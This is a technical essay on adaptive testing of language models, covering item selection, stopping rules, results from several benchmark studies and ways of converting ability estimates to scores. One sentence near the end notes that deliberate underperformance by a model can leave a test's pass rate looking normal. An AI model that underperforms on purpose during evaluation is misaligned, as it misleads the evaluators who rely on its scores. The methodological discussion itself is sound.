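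Some tests must also cover several topics in fixed proportions. For example, a programming test might require 40 percent debugging tasks when only 30 percent of the items so far have been debugging. A simple method is to find the topic furthest below its quota and give the most informative item from that topic. As Linacre points out, the topic may have no item near the test-taker's level, in which case the next item will be noticeably too easy or too hard. The shadow-test method instead assembles a complete test that meets all the quotas at every step, and then gives one item from it. This can work better when there are many quotas and few items, but it takes more computing and makes failures harder to diagnose.

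Quotas can therefore move a pass rate away from one half even when the ability estimate is good. If a model is far better at debugging than at the other topics, a single ability no longer describes it well, and quotas can hide this.

### The starting guess and the early stretch

Linacre says the choice of the first question isn't critical to measurement, though it may affect a nervous candidate. For language models, *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a random item, while Li and colleagues start with the item closest to an ability of zero. Evaluators who have tested an earlier version of a model could start from that version's ability estimate, which should save a few items if the two versions are similar.

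A poor starting guess matters more for the pass rate. A model two logits above the guess passes its first item 88 percent of the time. Under the hand rule, a pass moves it to an item at its own level. If it fails, the next item has difficulty −2, four logits below its ability, and it will probably pass several items in a row before it returns to items at its level. On average over all possible sequences, such a model passes about 62 percent of its first five items and between 57 and 58 percent of its first ten. By symmetry, a model two logits below the guess passes about 38 percent of its first five.

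With a worse starting guess, the hand rule is slow because its steps shrink even when the model passes every item or fails every item. Reaching an item four logits above the start takes at least four passes in a row, six logits takes at least 11, and eight takes at least 31. A model eight logits above the starting guess could pass nearly every item in a 30-item run. Estimates based on the whole record can recover faster. *Computerized Adaptive Testing: the easy part*, an essay on Rasch-based tests, reports simulated runs in which correcting a one-logit error in the starting guess took five or six items on average.

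Pass rates in short runs can be far from one half. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (Hirose, 2025) reports on an adaptive practice system for Japanese university students, mostly in mathematics, with runs of five to seven items. Of 138,143 responses, 35.3 percent were correct, and the rate ranged from 14 percent in probability and statistics to 42 percent in calculus. Hirose attributes the shortfall mainly to the small number of items in each run. But a short run could leave the pass rate either above or below one half, so the first items were probably also too hard for most of the students. The count also included abandoned questions. The 35 percent figure is therefore not a good guide to short runs in general.

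### When to stop

The usual measure of progress is the standard error. After n matched Rasch items it is 2/√n logits, so reaching a target of 0.3 takes 45 items. If the software also counts the information in a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 logit, 41 items are enough.

The formula assumes that every item matches the model's true ability, which the software can only estimate. Chang and Ying proved that an adaptive run using likelihood estimates still approaches this precision as the number of items grows, provided that the bank has items at every difficulty. In a short run, early mismatches reduce precision. For ten items the formula gives a standard error of 0.63 logits, slightly less than the 0.66 and 0.65 for models A and B, which each received at least one item far from their level.

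With a standard error of 0.3, the 95 percent range extends about 0.6 logits either side of the estimate. Zheng and colleagues, who use this target, also express precision as reliability. When abilities have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is one minus the squared standard error, so a standard error of 0.3 corresponds to a reliability of 0.91.

Testers can stop at a fixed number of items or at a target standard error. Han and Huh explain that a fixed length gives all test-takers a similar workload, which is fair to people sitting an exam. But it can measure some abilities less precisely than others, especially at the top of the scale if the bank has few hard items. A precision target evens this out by giving more items to models whose estimates are less precise. It needs a maximum number of items, because a model that is too strong or too weak for the bank may never reach the target.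 Li and colleagues allow between 30 and 500 items. Halkitis's test stops after 30 items, when standard errors are about 0.4 logits, or after 15 if the student has passed or failed all of them. Tests that only need to place someone above or below a fixed line can often stop sooner.

A precision target with a minimum and a maximum length seems the better choice for comparing language models, because fatigue and complaints about unequal test lengths aren't a concern. Its main weakness is that if item discriminations are overestimated, the calculated standard error will be too small and the run will stop too early.

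### Staircases in psychophysics

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, use a simpler adaptive test. In a hearing test, for example, the sound gets one step quieter after the listener detects it and one step louder after a miss. This "one-up one-down" staircase settles around the loudness that the listener detects half the time, because upward and downward moves are equally likely there.

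Other staircases make the task harder only after several correct answers. In a two-down one-up staircase, the sound gets quieter after two correct answers in a row and louder after any miss. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the chance of two in a row is p². *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software toolbox for hearing tests, derives the balance point by setting p² equal to one half, which makes p about 0.707. Requiring three or four correct answers in a row replaces p² with p³ or p⁴. The last column below converts the pass rates to logits on Rasch items.

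| Rule | Pass rate it settles at | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One-down one-up | 50% | 0 |
| Two-down one-up | 70.7% | 0.88 |
| Three-down one-up | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| Four-down one-up | 84.1% | 1.67 |

The pass rate here depends on the rule the researchers chose, so listeners with sharp and poor hearing end up with the same pass rate but reach it at different loudness levels. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*, report that conventional thresholds typically aim for 70.7 or 75 percent. A target above 50 percent makes sense when a listener has to choose between two options, since guessing alone gives 50 percent and a one-up one-down staircase would not settle at a useful level. The three-down rule's 79 percent is close to the 81 percent that Birnbaum's formula gives as the most informative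 pass rate for two-option items.

A staircase needs only a way to make the task harder or easier, not a calibrated item bank. Its steps usually stay the same size, so the difficulty keeps fluctuating around the target, and researchers estimate the target by averaging the points where the difficulty changes direction. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight of these reversals. Fixed steps can follow a listener's hearing threshold if it drifts during the test. The shrinking steps of the Robbins-Monro rule suit a language model better, because its weights normally stay the same throughout a run.

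The Robbins-Monro rule can target other pass rates if the chosen rate replaces one half, but it then moves by unequal amounts after passes and failures. In Joseph's example, the target is 25 percent and the search starts at exactly the right level. A pass on the first item, which happens one time in four, moves the search four logits away, and it needs at least 30 more items to get back. For an easier or harder test, it is safer to estimate ability from the whole record and then choose items a set distance from that estimate.

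## What adaptive tests of language models have achieved

The main trials of adaptive testing on language models used recorded answers. Researchers ran every model on every item of a benchmark, or took results that others had collected, and then used software to select items adaptively from those records. They could then compare the adaptive run with both the full benchmark and the same number of items drawn at random. Random items are the stricter comparison, because many benchmarks have so many redundant items that even a small random sample ranks models fairly well.

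### Gains from scoring and gains from selection

An adaptive test reports an ability instead of a raw pass rate, and it gives each model different items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each change separately. They tested checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save and repeatedly evaluate during pretraining, the first stage of training. An early checkpoint may do no better than chance while a late one passes most items.

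The researchers fitted the 2PL to the results of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They then tested six other models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each, on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. At each step the software gave the checkpoint the most informative unused item.

The methods were judged mainly by two measures, rank distance and variation, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank, by raw pass rate, on another benchmark that should measure the same capability. Variation is the sum of all the ups and downs in a model's score between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over all of training. A score that climbs steadily has a variation of about 1. A variation of 20 means that the score moved 20 times as far as its net change, so most of the movement was noise.

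| Items | Rank distance: random items, pass rate | Rank distance: random items, ability | Rank distance: adaptive | Variation: random items, pass rate | Variation: random items, ability | Variation: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

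At 100 items, scoring by ability instead of pass rate reduced the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6, and adaptive selection reduced it further to 8.7. Ability scoring reduced variation only slightly, from 19.8 to 17.8, while adaptive selection brought it down to 6.1. Ability scoring accounted for most of the improvement in rank distance at every test length. Adaptive selection accounted for most of the reduction in variation in tests of 50 or more items, but ability scoring contributed more at 10 items.

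This is roughly what the theory predicts. Ability scoring gives less weight to items that separate models poorly, including faulty ones. Adaptive selection reduces the standard error, so the score varies less between checkpoints. It also picks almost no faulty items. A random sample of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive run of the same length.

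Some of these averages are unreliable. The rank distance for random items rose from 15.2 to 16.9 when the sample doubled from 50 to 100, though more data should not increase it. The pass rate on the full benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, worse than the 10.2 for 500 random items, probably because variation is calculated by dividing by the net change, so a model that barely improves on a benchmark can dominate the average. The evidence that adaptive selection reduces variation is stronger than the evidence for how much, because in the 100-item comparison it had the lowest variation on all six benchmarks and for all six models.

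Earlier critics had written of a "false promise of item response theory" because short benchmarks built with it gave noisier results. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem with tinyBenchmarks, a fixed 100-item subset scored with item response theory. Its variation was 30.5, against 19.8 for 100 random items scored by pass rate. But the noise came more from the fixed subset than from the theory, since the same kind of scoring gave much steadier results when the items suited the checkpoint.

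Ability scores also kept rising where pass rates had levelled off. Over the last 30 percent of one model's training, its estimated ability rose until the end, but its pass rate on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses how a situation continues, showed no consistent improvement.

Li and colleagues found further evidence for ability scoring in a study of more than 3,000 models. They split each of five benchmarks into random halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two rankings correlated at 0.943 by pass rate and 0.981 by ability. On the other four benchmarks, ability scoring raised the correlation by about 0.01 or less. The gain was larger across related benchmarks. Rankings on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, correlated with rankings on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions at 0.504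 by pass rate and 0.738 by ability. None of these comparisons used adaptive selection, so an evaluator can get this benefit without running an adaptive test.

Ability scores can mislead when one scale covers several benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues first tried a single scale for all six benchmarks. One model they tested, Amber, becomes less truthful during pretraining, and its pass rate on TruthfulQA falls. Its estimated ability on the shared scale rose anyway, because the fit gave more weight to TruthfulQA items whose results moved with those on the other benchmarks. The researchers therefore gave each benchmark its own scale.

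### How few items are enough

The best-known saving comes from ATLAS, the adaptive test that Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They calibrated the 3PL on 90 percent of their models and tested the rest. ATLAS updates its estimate of a model's ability with the EAP method and stops when the standard error reaches a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Each test has at least 30 items and at most 500.

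The table shows results for the strictest target. The ability errors are average distances from the ability estimated on the whole bank, on a scale where the models' abilities range from about −3 to 3. The score errors are average distances, in percentage points, between the true pass rate on the whole bank and the rate the researchers reconstructed from each short test.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error: ATLAS | Ability error: 100 random items | Score error: ATLAS | Score error: 100 random items |
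|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

On HellaSwag, ATLAS used 41 items instead of 5,600 and estimated ability with less error than a sample of 100 random items. On all five benchmarks, it estimated ability at least as well as the random sample did, with fewer items. But the random sample estimated the ordinary benchmark score more accurately on TruthfulQA, ARC and GSM8K. This is partly because the random sample was larger. But if random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 70 random GSM8K items would have an error of about 3.1 points, still less than the 3.9 for ATLAS. Items that measure ability well are not necessarily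 typical of the benchmark.

The ability estimates were also less precise than the stopping rule implied. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.1, the average error should be about 0.08. The error on ARC and TruthfulQA was close to that or smaller, but on the other three benchmarks it was nearly twice as large. Part of the gap arose because the researchers used different estimation methods for the short run and the whole bank. With EAP for both, the HellaSwag error drops to 0.087, but the errors on WinoGrande and GSM8K stay near 0.14, which suggests that the standard errors calculated for those two benchmarks were too small.

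Relaxing the target from 0.1 to 0.3 shortened runs to between 30 and 32 items, at or near the minimum. The ability error rose only from 0.157 to 0.165 on HellaSwag, but it rose more on ARC, from 0.084 to 0.117.

### Where random items did as well or better

The largest reduction in test length and the clearest failure both came from safety benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the Fluid Benchmarking method to six of them, counting a safe response as a pass. In each of 70 to 100 trials, they set aside ten randomly chosen models, calibrated the 2PL on the rest, ranked the ten with a short test, and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. For five benchmarks, the table gives the shortest tested length at which the adaptive ranking reached a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. On SafetyBench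 the adaptive ranking never reached 0.90, so that row gives the longest length tested.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Correlation: adaptive | Correlation: random items, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
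| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six items instead of 5,694 shortens the test by 99.9 percent, but 38 random items from AIR-Bench, a reduction of 99.3 percent, already reached a correlation of 0.93. Most of the reduction is therefore possible because the benchmark is repetitive, and adaptive selection accounts for the further drop from a few dozen items to six. A correlation of 0.90 is also easy to reach with ten models. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on would put every model in the wrong place and still leave a correlation of 0.94. Six items can roughly indicate which models are safer, but they can't show which of two similar models is safer.

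On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test led at first, with about 0.71 against 0.46 after 19 items. Random selection later did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

Calibration may explain the reversal. SafetyBench had results from only 29 models. The researchers set ten aside and estimated the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 questions from the other 19. With so few models, many of the highest discrimination estimates will be too high, and the information rule tends to pick the questions with those overestimates. The scoring seems sound, because random questions scored by ability also reached 0.97. A fixed subset that had to include questions from every quarter of the difficulty range also did better than the adaptive test, with 0.91.

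Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much the items' discriminations vary before deciding to test adaptively, because adaptive selection can help more when a few items discriminate much better than the rest. Their own results fit this rule only loosely. SafetyBench had the second most varied discriminations of the six benchmarks, and SimpleSafetyTests, where selection helped a good deal, had the least varied. Comparing short adaptive and random tests on past results takes more work but shows directly whether adaptive selection helps.

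### Scores that are not pass or fail

Many tasks for language models, such as summaries and translations, have no right answer, and evaluators grade them on a continuous scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapted the method to scores between 0 and 1. In their version, Rasch's curve gives a model's expected score, μ, instead of its chance of passing. The actual score varies around μ in a bell curve with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k is a noise level estimated for each dataset and metric. They choose items by the quantity

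information = μ(1 − μ) / k

which is highest when the expected score is one half. The one-half rule therefore carries over, as an average score instead of a pass rate. The full formula has a second term, which the researchers leave out because it would not change the order of the items in eight of their nine tests.

They also changed the stopping rule. Their software compares models adjacent in the current ranking and stops when there is 95 percent confidence in the order of every pair or the budget runs out. It gives further items only to models in pairs whose order is still uncertain, with priority to the model that is cheaper to run.

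The trial covered 21 models and nine combinations of dataset and metric, with metrics that included translation quality and grades given by another language model. The researchers repeatedly set aside four models and ranked them on a budget of about 20 items per model. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The adaptive method averaged 0.75, a fixed set of the items that best separated earlier models averaged 0.71, and random items averaged 0.62.

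Four models form six pairs, so those averages correspond to about 0.75, 1.1 and 0.9 pairs in the wrong order. Adaptive selection was clearly better than random items but only slightly better than the fixed set. Adaptive selection and the fixed set were each best on four of the nine combinations, and random items were best on the remaining one.

The adaptive method also reports its uncertainty. When it rated one model above another, it was right 99 percent of the time, but it rated 51 percent of pairs as ties, compared with 26 percent in the full data. Stopping early used 32 percent fewer items than giving every model the same number, and lowered τ only from 0.78 to 0.75.

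### A production agent at Meta

In the most practical test so far, the team ended up choosing a fixed subset of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers re-evaluate it whenever they change its model, prompts or tools, and running its main 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. From records of 574 evaluations over 52 days, the researchers used the first 287 for calibration and the later 287 to test each method.

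The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when estimating the agent's pass rate on the full benchmark. The fixed subset takes questions evenly from the whole range of difficulty. The multidimensional test estimates several abilities for each version of the agent instead of one, and picks the question that most reduces the combined uncertainty about them.

| Questions | Random | Fixed subset | Rasch adaptive | Multidimensional adaptive |
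|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 30 | 5.86 | 4.35 | 6.50 | 3.27 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 150 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 1.44 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Adaptive testing with the Rasch model was worse than random sampling on tests of 10 to 50 questions, about equal at 75 and 100, and better from 150 upwards. The multidimensional adaptive test beat both of these, and the fixed subset in the table, at every length. Another fixed subset, built by grouping questions with similar past results, was slightly better than the multidimensional test at 50 questions (2.77 against 2.81).

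She and Lin attribute the difference between the two adaptive tests to the number of abilities. Suppose one change makes the agent better at reading tables and another makes it better at choosing tools. A single ability can't represent both, and the first ten questions may mostly test one of them. The software then uses that ability to predict the results on the 509 questions it skipped, so the error affects the whole estimate. After 400 questions, it has only 119 results left to predict, so poor predictions change the estimate little.

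Unstable questions may have made this worse. An agent can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next without any change in ability. If every version passes a question about half the time by luck, Rasch's formula, which ignores discrimination, treats it as perfectly matched. The Rasch rule therefore selects such questions more often than random sampling would.

The team nevertheless deployed the fixed subset, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, because Meta's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, which doesn't suit a test that chooses them one at a time. With a fixed subset, developers also know the workload in advance and can see which questions the agent used to pass and now fails. That is hard to see when each version of the agent answers different questions.

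The developers lost fairly little accuracy by not using the multidimensional test. At 200 questions the error was 1.40 points instead of 1.03, and they could get below 1.03 by running 300 questions from the fixed subset. A team that can run questions in parallel may finish those 300 sooner than 200 in sequence, though running them takes more computation.

The fixed subset also stayed accurate without recalibration. At 200 questions, it estimated the scores of five other families of agents with an error of 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling. A version calibrated on 14 evaluations from a single day was as accurate at that length as one calibrated on four weeks of evaluations. She and Lin did not run these checks on the adaptive tests, so it is unknown which method would stay accurate longer.

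Reusing old results worked less well. The researchers tried skipping questions that the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed in the past week and filling in the usual result. This method had an error of 1.54 points when it ran 69 percent of the benchmark, compared with 0.93 for random sampling at about the same length. It still ranked versions of the agent accurately, probably because the filled-in results shifted most scores in a similar way.

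Ndzomga proposed limiting agent benchmarks to tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. This selection would be as easy to run as Meta's fixed subset, but it keeps only the tasks that best distinguish between typical agents. Meta's subset also keeps easy and hard questions, so that its pass rate stays close to that of the full benchmark.

### The cost of calibration

The reported savings leave out the work of calibration. Balkır and colleagues calculate that their method starts to save work overall after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A company that tests a new version every day would reach that number within a few months, but a laboratory comparing ten models once would do less work by running the full benchmark. Public leaderboards can supply free calibration data, as they did for Hofmann and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

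In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford train a model to predict an item's difficulty from its text, so that a new item needs fewer answers from earlier models, or none. They also generate new items at a requested difficulty, which could fill gaps in an item bank. Rough predictions are good enough for choosing items, since an imperfect match in difficulty loses little information. Errors matter more in the final ability estimate. If the predicted difficulties of all the hard items are half a logit too high, the ability estimates for strong models will also be about half a logit too high.

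Calibration also becomes less accurate for newer models. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping target, the average ability error was 0.126, 50% higher than the 0.084 in a random split of old and new models. Leaving out all models of one design, the Mixtral family, raised the error from 0.084 to only 0.091. In this one comparison, the items therefore seem to carry over better to a different kind of model than to a newer generation.

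A change of model family can be more damaging to a fixed subset. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. Their fixed subset ordered the three perfectly on five of the nine combinations but almost backwards on both TruthfulQA metrics. The adaptive method did much better on those two and had a higher average τ, 0.76 against 0.63. But with only three models, reversing one pair changes τ by 0.67.

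Models much stronger than any in the calibration data cause a problem that better item selection can't solve. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model passed all receive the same maximum difficulty. A strong enough new model will quickly reach these items, and their difficulty ratings won't show which are harder. They recommend refitting the item bank regularly, which adds to the cost.

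### How close the pass rates come to one half

None of the papers by Hofmann and colleagues, Li and colleagues, She and Lin, or Spagliardi and colleagues reports raw pass rates for its adaptive runs. The nearest published figures are those given earlier for tests of people, from Eggen and Verschoor's simulations and Hirose's practice runs. The one-half pass rate is still a theoretical prediction for language models.

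Some runs must have had pass rates far above one half. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied gave safe responses to more than 95 percent of the 1,000 items, so each failed at most 49. Such a model would pass at least 81 percent of a 260-item run, one of the lengths the researchers report, whichever items the software chose. A model with a safety score of 0.999 failed only one item, so it would pass at least 98 percent of a 51-item run.

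When a run uses most of a bank, its pass rate also gets closer to the ordinary benchmark score. If Meta's agent passed 80 percent of the 519 questions, it would pass at least 74 percent of any 400 of them. For MMLU, Li and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test in each subject, and some subjects had very few questions. With the strictest stopping target, every model answered all 77 questions in college chemistry and all 99 in jurisprudence, so the raw pass rate in those subjects is the score on the whole bank.

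The pass rate also depends on the statistical model, even for the same questions. Fluid Benchmarking uses the 2PL, so it selects items with an expected pass rate of one half, including lucky guesses. ATLAS uses the 3PL and should select items with a higher expected pass rate on multiple-choice questions. A language model could therefore have noticeably different pass rates on the HellaSwag versions of the two tests, even if both tests measure it equally well.

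Anyone could check these predictions without new calls to a language model by replaying the runs against recorded answers and counting the passes. Hofmann and colleagues released their code and data, and Li and colleagues released their code and calibrated item banks.

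## What a finished run's pass rate says, and what to report instead

When a finished run has a pass rate near one half, the evaluator can conclude that the software found items at the model's level. To learn what that level is, the evaluator has to look at how difficult the items were.

Wright's formula estimates a model's ability by adding the logarithm of passes over failures to the average difficulty of its items. The pass rate contributes little to this estimate because a rate between 40 and 60 percent moves it by at most 0.41 logits, whereas the average difficulty of two models' items can differ by several logits.

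Pass rates can even put models in the wrong order. Say model C passes 55 percent of items with an average difficulty of 0.5, and model D passes 47 percent of items with an average difficulty of 1.6. Their estimated abilities are about 0.70 and 1.48, so D ranks higher despite its lower pass rate.

Evaluators should therefore rank models by ability, never by raw pass rate, and report each estimate's standard error. If C and D both have a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 logits. The 95 percent range for D's lead is −0.05 to 1.61 logits, so D is probably stronger, but a tie is possible. Evaluators should also keep a complete log of each run, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends, because models that took different items are hard to compare or retest without one. If every item and answer is recorded, anyone can recalculate the abilities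 after the items are recalibrated.

### Turning ability back into a familiar score

An ability of 1.48 logits means little to most readers, who would rather know how the model would do on a benchmark they recognise. That benchmark can serve as a reference set, a fixed set of items on which a pass rate has an agreed meaning. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, worked out how to estimate a model's score on such a set from a few of its items. Their estimator, p-IRT (short for "performance-IRT"), counts the answers the model gave and fills in the rest with predictions:

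estimated pass rate = (passes on items given + sum of predicted pass probabilities on items not given) / number of items in the reference set

In one example, a reference set has 100 Rasch items, 20 at each of five difficulties. Model E answers ten of them in an adaptive run and passes five. Its estimated ability is 1, because we would expect a model with that ability to pass five of those ten.

| Difficulty | Items given | Items not given | Predicted chance of passing | Predicted passes on items not given |
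|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 20 | 95% | 19.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 20 | 88% | 17.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 73% | 13.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 27% | 4.8 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | | 61.7 |

Adding the five observed passes gives 66.7 out of 100, so model E's estimated score is 67 percent. A weaker model F, with an ability of −1, could also pass five of its ten items, but its estimated score would be 33 percent. After ten items, each score has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

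Evaluators can also plot the predicted pass rate on the whole reference set against ability, which gives an expected-score curve. Under Rasch's formula, the curve's value at the likelihood estimate is the same as the p-IRT result, because at that ability the expected number of passes on the items taken equals the observed number. With other formulas or Bayesian estimates, the two results can differ slightly.

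In a short run, nearly all of the score comes from predicted answers. When ATLAS gave a model 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, the observed answers made up less than one percent of the total. Polo and colleagues proved that p-IRT approaches the best possible prediction as the number of items grows, but they assumed that the formula is right and that the item parameters are known exactly. They warn that the estimate gets worse if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

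They also devised gp-IRT, which averages p-IRT with a weighted pass rate on the items given. According to She and Lin, the pass rate counts for more when earlier predictions were badly off or when the model has answered more items. The blend suits a fixed subset in which each item represents a group of similar ones. She and Lin used plain p-IRT for their adaptive runs because the software had picked informative items instead of representative ones.

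### Why reweighting can't repair the raw rate

Pollsters have a standard remedy for unrepresentative samples. If they interview city dwellers at twice the normal rate, they count each of their answers half as much. More generally, they divide each answer by the probability of having sampled that person.

The same method would work for a test if every item had some chance of selection. Suppose the software picks item j with probability q, and the model's result on it is z (one for a pass, zero for a failure). Dividing the result by the probability gives z/q. On average over the possible picks, item j then contributes q × z/q, which is z, so every item counts equally, as it would in the full benchmark.

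If q is zero, the software never picks the item, so the item contributes nothing. An adaptive test that always gives the single best item picks that item with probability one at each step and every other item with probability zero. Weighting the collected answers cannot make up for items that had no chance of being picked.

In the example, model E was given none of the 40 easiest items. The fitted curve predicts that it would pass about 37 of them. If it has a gap in basic knowledge and would pass only 25, its real score is about 12 points lower than estimated, and neither p-IRT nor reweighting would reveal the error.

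A little randomness doesn't solve this. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so each of those has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, and the other items still have no chance.

### Giving every item a known chance

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) give every item a chance of being selected at every step. Their method, factorized active querying, starts with a statistical model fitted to earlier language models' answers. This statistical model describes each language model and each item by a short list of numbers, and uses how well the two lists match to predict whether the language model will pass the item. The method updates the new language model's list after every answer.

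At each step, the software draws the next question at random from the whole bank, with unequal probabilities. Early on, it favours questions that would improve its predictions most. Later, it favours questions whose results are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues showed that, in an idealised version of the problem, the best selection probability is proportional to √(P(1 − P)), where P is the predicted chance of passing. This is again highest when P is one half, but it falls off gently. A question with a 90 percent chance of a pass gets three fifths as much weight as one with a 50 percent chance, and a question with a 99 percent chance gets one fifth as much. The software also spreads a small share of the probability, typically 5 percent, evenly over the bank so that every question can still be drawn.

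Each answer then produces its own estimate of the score on the full benchmark:

estimate = average predicted chance over the bank + (result − predicted chance) / (number of questions × selection probability)

Suppose the average prediction for a bank of 100 questions is 60 percent. The software draws, with probability 0.005, a question that the model is predicted to have a 90 percent chance of passing. If the model passes, the correction is 0.1/0.5, and the estimate is 80 percent. If it fails, the correction is −0.9/0.5, and the estimate is minus 120 percent. A single estimate can be absurd, but the final score averages the estimates from the whole run. The corrections cancel any bias in the predictions, as before, so poor predictions make the score less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

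Wu and colleagues tried this on recorded answers from about 4,400 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, 1,500 adaptive queries gave a confidence interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones would. With complete historical data, the method needed between a quarter and a fifth as many queries as random sampling. The strongest alternative that also came with a guarantee would have needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many queries to match it. The method's 95 percent intervals contained the true score about 95 percent of the time, for older and newer models and for weak and strong ones. Its advantage was modest when the researchers had only 0.1 percent of the historical answers.

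The guarantee holds only for long enough runs. The shortest runs in the trial used 2.5 percent of the bank, or about 300 MMLU-Pro questions, far more than ATLAS needed on HellaSwag. The software must also allow the same question to be drawn twice, because simple versions that avoid repeats can produce intervals that are too narrow. For a run of 40 or 50 items, p-IRT is the practical choice, and the evaluator should state that the score depends on the fitted curve. If a benchmark score must be valid without relying on that curve and the evaluator can run several hundred items, randomized selection is safer.

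### When the rate is far from one half

Given the spread of pass rates in Eggen and Verschoor's simulations, a single run of 40 items could end at 35 or 65 percent by chance. Larger departures from one half, or the same departure in run after run, usually have one of the causes below.

| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high or low rate after a few items | The run is too short, or it started far from the model's level | Are the difficulties still climbing or falling steadily? | Continue until the standard error reaches its target |
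| A high rate in a long run | The bank is too easy | Has the model used up the hardest items? | Treat the ability as uncertain at the top and add harder items |
| A low rate in a long run | The bank is too hard | Has the model used up the easiest items? | Treat the ability as uncertain at the bottom and add easier items |
| Rates above one half for most models | A guessing floor | Are the rates near the best one for the format, such as 68% for four options? | Score with a formula that includes the floor |
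| Rates scattered on both sides of one half | Selection led by discrimination | Are the chosen items off-level but unusually sharp? | Keep the estimate, if the scoring uses the discriminations |

The ability estimate can still be sound when guessing or discrimination shifts the pass rate, as long as the scoring formula accounts for them. A bank that is too easy or too hard is a bigger problem for the estimate. Suppose a strong model passes 40 of 45 equally difficult items, which puts its estimated ability 2.1 logits above their difficulty. If two of the five failures came from faulty items, the correct score is 40 out of 43, and the estimate rises to 2.6 logits. Those two items change the estimate by half a logit because it depends on so few failures.

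Nor does a rate near one half prove that all is well, since miscalibrated items or deliberate underperformance can leave it there.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports AI capability as a level of difficulty instead of a pass rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the model may take much less. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The test isn't adaptive, because each model attempts the whole suite, but the time horizon, like ability, doesn't rise just because someone adds easy tasks that the model passes.

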